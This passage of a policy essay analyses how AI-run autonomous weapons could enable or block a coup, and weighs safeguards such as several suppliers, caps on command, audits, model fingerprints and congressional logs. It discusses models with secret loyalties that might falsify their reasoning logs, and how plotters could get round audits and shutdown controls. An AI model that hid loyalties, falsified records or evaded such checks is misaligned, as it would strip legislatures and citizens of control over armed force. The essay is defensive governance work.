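Suppose a plotter needs 20 units, and each unit's commander independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that none refuses is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Now suppose machines running a single AI model replace the commanders, and the model also has a 10 percent chance of refusing. All 20 units make the same decision, so the chance that none refuses is 90 percent.

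But a coup may survive some refusals. The table shows how likely the plotter is to get enough units.

| Refusals the coup can survive | With 20 independent commanders | With one model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 90% |
| Up to two | 68% | 90% |
| Up to four | 96% | 90% |

A plotter who can spare four units does slightly better with the commanders than with the single model, because five or more commanders will rarely refuse, whereas he loses every unit if the model refuses. Independent decisions protect a country much better if each commander is quite likely to refuse. If each commander and the model had a 50 percent chance of refusing, the same plotter would succeed less than 1 percent of the time with 20 commanders, but half the time with the model.

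Human commanders also watch each other, so one open refusal may encourage more. Machines running the same model don't give each other this kind of signal. A leader might also be able to find out beforehand whether the machines would help him, whereas sounding out 20 commanders would risk one of them reporting him.

A shared fault can disable a lawful defense too. Suppose the 20 units are guarding parliament, and the model has a 10 percent chance of mistaking the order to defend it for an illegal one. Parliament would then lose its entire guard one time in ten. Twenty commanders who each had an independent 10 percent chance of making that mistake would almost never all make it together.

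### What each safeguard could stop

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce the rules, and wider sharing of access and authority. Five of the main safeguards work against different plotters:

| Safeguard | What it could stop | What it would miss | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | One company's secret loyalty | A president who gives every supplier the same instructions | The defense department, through its purchases |
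| A cap on the force one person can direct | One commander acting alone | Commanders whom the same plotter chose | The defense secretary, unless a statute sets the cap |
| Independent audits | A secret loyalty | An open singular loyalty | The company, by refusing access, or a customer that stops requiring audits |
| Shared approval of changes | One person quietly altering a model or its rules | Approvers who all answer to the same person | Whoever appoints the approvers or can change the approval rule |
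| Access for legislatures and courts | Abuses that depend on secrecy | A coup that is over before they can respond | The executive, by withholding records |

A president could defeat nearly all of these safeguards if they existed only as executive policy. Companies could still check each other's products, but they would find it much harder to resist a government that wanted every machine to obey one man.

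### Several suppliers

A second supplier helps less than one might expect. Suppose each supplier's model independently has a 5 percent chance of carrying a secret loyalty.

| Arrangement | Chance that a plotter can use half the force or more | Chance that a plotter can disable half the force or more |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 5% | 5% |
| Two suppliers, each running half the machines | About 10% | About 10% |
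| Both suppliers' models on every machine, one acting and the other able to stop it | At most 0.25% | About 10% |

Dividing the machines between two suppliers makes it very unlikely that one plotter controls them all, but it nearly doubles the chance that some plotter controls half of them, which is more than enough if a coup needs only a tenth.

Davidson suggests the third arrangement, in which one company's model controls a robot and another company's model can shut it down. A plotter would need both models to be loyal to him to use the robots but only one to disable them, so this protection against a coup makes the army easier to paralyze.

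The suppliers must also be independent of each other. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that several weapons makers might use AI from one company to design their products. If that AI had a secret loyalty, every product could inherit it. They therefore want weapons makers to use AI systems from different companies in the design work as well as in the finished weapons.

Having several competing suppliers protects a country from one company's secret loyalty, but it also weakens any one supplier's refusal, as Anthropic found. If one company refuses to build a president an army loyal to him, he can turn to another.

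The report also proposes that people control a remote off switch for autonomous weapons, one that does not depend on the AI model's judgment. The switch could stop an attack even if every supplier's model had failed. But whoever held it could also disable weapons being used in a lawful defense, so several officials outside the operational chain of command should probably have to agree before anyone uses it.

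### A cap on the force one person can direct

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe two ways of dividing control of autonomous weapons. An army could keep its existing ranks and put each small group of weapons under a different junior officer, so that a general could direct a large force only through human subordinates. Or the weapons could act as one large group, with several people approving their orders. Larger changes to the weapons' objectives could require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order.

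The first version should be easier for an army to accept because it resembles the present chain of command. It also leaves people able to refuse. But an army would have to give up some of the savings from automation, and a general would still choose many of the junior officers. If a tenth of the force could carry out a coup, a cap of 5 percent would stop one officer acting alone but not two acting together.

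Shared approval of orders works better for a planned operation than for defense against a sudden attack. Choosing the approvers raises the same questions as *k*-of-*n* approval of a nuclear launch.

The report also proposes a rule, which it calls more speculative, that autonomous weapons could never fire on citizens inside their own country. They could still fight foreign invaders or hostile AI systems there, but only human soldiers could deal with a human insurrection. Forethought's 2026 proposals include geofencing, which would use software to confine weapons to particular areas.

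This is a good rule because a coup would still need human cooperation. But the word "fire" is too narrow. Unarmed drones or vehicles could block the road to parliament, so a statute should cover blocking and detaining people as well. The president should also not be able to get around it by declaring the people in the road foreign agents.

### Audits and shared approval of changes

An audit for secret loyalties tests whether a model has aims that its developer has not disclosed. Research so far suggests that outside testing catches few hidden loyalties and that checks on the training data are more reliable (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026). Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want independent auditors to see the model's internals, its training data, and ideally the code that produced both.

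Companies will not welcome this, since auditors would see their most valuable secrets. If a company refuses, the report suggests that its own staff could audit with full access while outsiders audit with less. That would be better than no audit, but the staff work for the chief executive, who is one of the people the audit is meant to guard against.

Banerjee and Aarne think the main defenses against such tampering are all seriously underdeveloped, and they doubt that market incentives alone will get better ones funded. They recommend that the American government organize exercises in which intelligence teams test AI companies' security and private specialists try to corrupt advanced models. These exercises would show whether an audit works before an army has to rely on it.

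An audit also cannot detect changes made afterward. The report therefore recommends having different teams handle different stages of a model's development, having several people review the code, and keeping a digital fingerprint of the finished model. The fingerprint is a short string computed from the numbers that make up the model, and almost any alteration to the model changes it. If an auditor, the army and a congressional office each kept a copy of the fingerprint, any of them could check that the machines were running the model the auditor had approved. The fingerprint would not show whether that model was safe.

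The rules around the model need the same care. A singular loyalty might consist of one line that sets whose orders come first, and an audit of the model's hidden aims would not detect it. Several people from separate offices should have to approve any change to that line, and any change to the approval rule itself. Otherwise an official could remove the approval rule and then make any change alone.

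Requiring a committee to approve every security repair is risky, because an enemy who has found a weakness can exploit it before the committee decides. One officer could be allowed to install an urgent repair that stays in place for a few days while the rest of the committee reviews it. The officer should not be able to use this power to change who commands the machines.

Stix and colleagues propose two oversight bodies inside AI companies. An Internal Deployment Team would monitor how staff use the most advanced systems, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise important decisions. They also want companies to tell selected government agencies what those systems can do. Telling the legislature as well would be important if the head of state were the threat.

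### Oversight by Congress and the courts

Companies often cannot see how a government uses their models, because contracts may forbid them to keep the data. Legislatures often lack both the access and the expertise. Forethought's 2026 proposals would give Congress and the courts more information of their own:

- Agencies would log all their use of AI, and the logs would count as federal records.
- Software would automatically report suspicious behavior by AI systems to a congressional committee, or to a court like the one that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance.
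- Whistleblowers in national security agencies would have more freedom to talk to Congress.
- The Government Accountability Office would have more capacity to audit AI in those agencies.

Logs and automatic reports could partly make up for the leaks lost when machines replace officials. Forethought thinks AI may even be easier to audit than people, since it can leave a written record of its reasoning that other AI systems can search. This holds only if the record is accurate and complete, and a system with a secret loyalty might falsify it or leave things out.

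Who keeps the logs matters even more. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that agencies mostly control the records on which congressional oversight depends. A president planning a coup would withhold the incriminating ones. A copy of every log should therefore go automatically to storage the executive cannot alter, so that agencies cannot choose what to send. That storage would be a prime target for foreign spies, so Congress would have to protect it as well as the Pentagon protects its own secrets.

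Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) propose in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorizing an autonomous cyber weapon for offensive operations that could affect civilian infrastructure. They examined oversight bodies in the United States, Britain, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to secret material often bar them from information about particular ongoing operations.

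Their proposal would also let the committee hold closed sessions to question the technical staff who had reviewed the weapon. An agency can easily write a misleading summary, but its staff would have more trouble keeping a false story consistent under repeated questioning. Malik and colleagues admit that nobody seems to have tested this idea in secret oversight.

A similar notice would help against a slow build-up of machines loyal to one person. But 72 hours is far too long to wait during the coup itself, since Yoon's attempt was over in one night. An order to use autonomous forces against people inside the country would have to reach the legislature before the machines moved.

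Courts face the same problem of speed. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask, but do not settle, whether the executive's AI systems could obey court orders automatically and how judges could be sure they had accurate information about what the systems were doing.

Automated forces that obey every court order could help a court seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that if powerful AI systems fully deferred to a committee that interpreted their rules, the committee could stage a coup. Soldiers today would be unlikely to support a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the legislature and the executive, but machines built to accept every ruling might. Courts should therefore be able to stop automated forces but not deploy them.

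Oversight also depends on Congress being willing to do it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that congressional support agencies could run AI tools that watch for important executive decisions. That would make oversight easier for overworked staff, but it could not compel legislators who found oversight politically risky. Forethought expects Congress to be more interested when the president's opponents control it. A president whose party controls both houses is therefore the most likely to escape these checks. Forethought also notes that the annual defense and intelligence bills offer regular chances to pass new rules.

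### Objections

Skeptics can fairly call the scenario speculative. It depends on machines that no army has, and nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent but calls the number "very made up". Basing an expensive policy on that figure would be a mistake.

Several of the safeguards are worth having anyway. Logs would help to expose unlawful surveillance with today's software, and a ban on using armed drones against citizens would disrupt little while the army has no plans to use them that way. Rules would also be harder to impose later, because the people who control an automated force will have more power to resist them. The case for putting two suppliers' models on every robot is weaker, and a government could reasonably wait to require them until robots that can replace soldiers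 are closer.

Armies will object that divided command weakens a country against its enemies. Getting several approvals may take too long during an attack, as may getting a second signature on nuclear orders. A machine is also easier to disable if models from two suppliers can stop it. Forethought accepts that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition, and it prefers safeguards that do not noticeably reduce what the military can do.

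Requiring several people to approve an order would mostly delay operations that are unlikely to be part of a coup, so lawmakers can avoid much of the delay by exempting those operations. One officer could still be allowed to shoot down incoming missiles or defend a ship. There is usually time for several people to approve moving a large autonomous force into the capital. A foreign invasion would need an exception, but someone other than the president should have to confirm that it was taking place.

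Machines that refuse to help with a coup might also make a country too stable. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, points out in his interview with Davidson that the United States began with an illegal separation from Britain. Davidson concedes that even a sensible way of building law-following AI could lock in too much. If California tried to break away illegally and most Americans supported it, an automated army's design would already determine whether it intervened, perhaps in a way nobody had deliberately chosen. This is another argument for leaving the use of force inside the country to people, who can still take account of what the public wants.

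A political objection is that a leader who wanted to seize power would remove the safeguards first. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that the leader could not remove all of them alone, because a government cannot unilaterally change a company's terms of service, for example. The Anthropic dispute has since weakened that example, because the Pentagon could punish the company and buy from another supplier.

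Their other replies are more convincing. One is that many leaders are opportunists who would seize power only if it were easy, so a safeguard can deter them just by making it harder. Another is that removing a safeguard that other powerful people value would provoke resistance and warn them while they could still respond. That warning is useful only if the removal is public and happens well before the machines are in place.

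A leader might keep the safeguards in place and learn to get around them. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that a new government inherits its predecessor's oversight procedures and can study them from within. Fixed tests and repeatable checks make officials' decisions easier to follow, but a dishonest successor can also learn from them what will pass. Auditors should therefore keep some of their tests secret and change them often, while the rules stay public.

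The hardest problem may be that a leader who fears someone else's coup can present his own as a defense. A president who suspected a company of building secret loyalties into the army's machines could justify demanding that they obey only him. The company's executives might see this as preparation for a dictatorship and decide to keep some control after all. Generals watching both might take over the machines before either could use them. Each group's precautions would give the others more reason to fear a coup, even if nobody had wanted one at the start.

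Safeguards can ease this fear if everyone can check them. The president would have less reason to demand personal obedience if independent auditors had examined the company's model. Letting Congress see whose orders the machines are programmed to prioritize would also give the company less reason to worry about him. No emergency clause should let one person suspend these checks by announcing that a coup is coming.

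Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also appeal to a "veil of ignorance". Since nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have an interest in preventing anyone from doing so. The argument is weak for a president who already commands the drones and knows who is in that position. It would work better for a law that took effect only after the next presidential election, because neither party could be sure when passing it whose president it would restrain.
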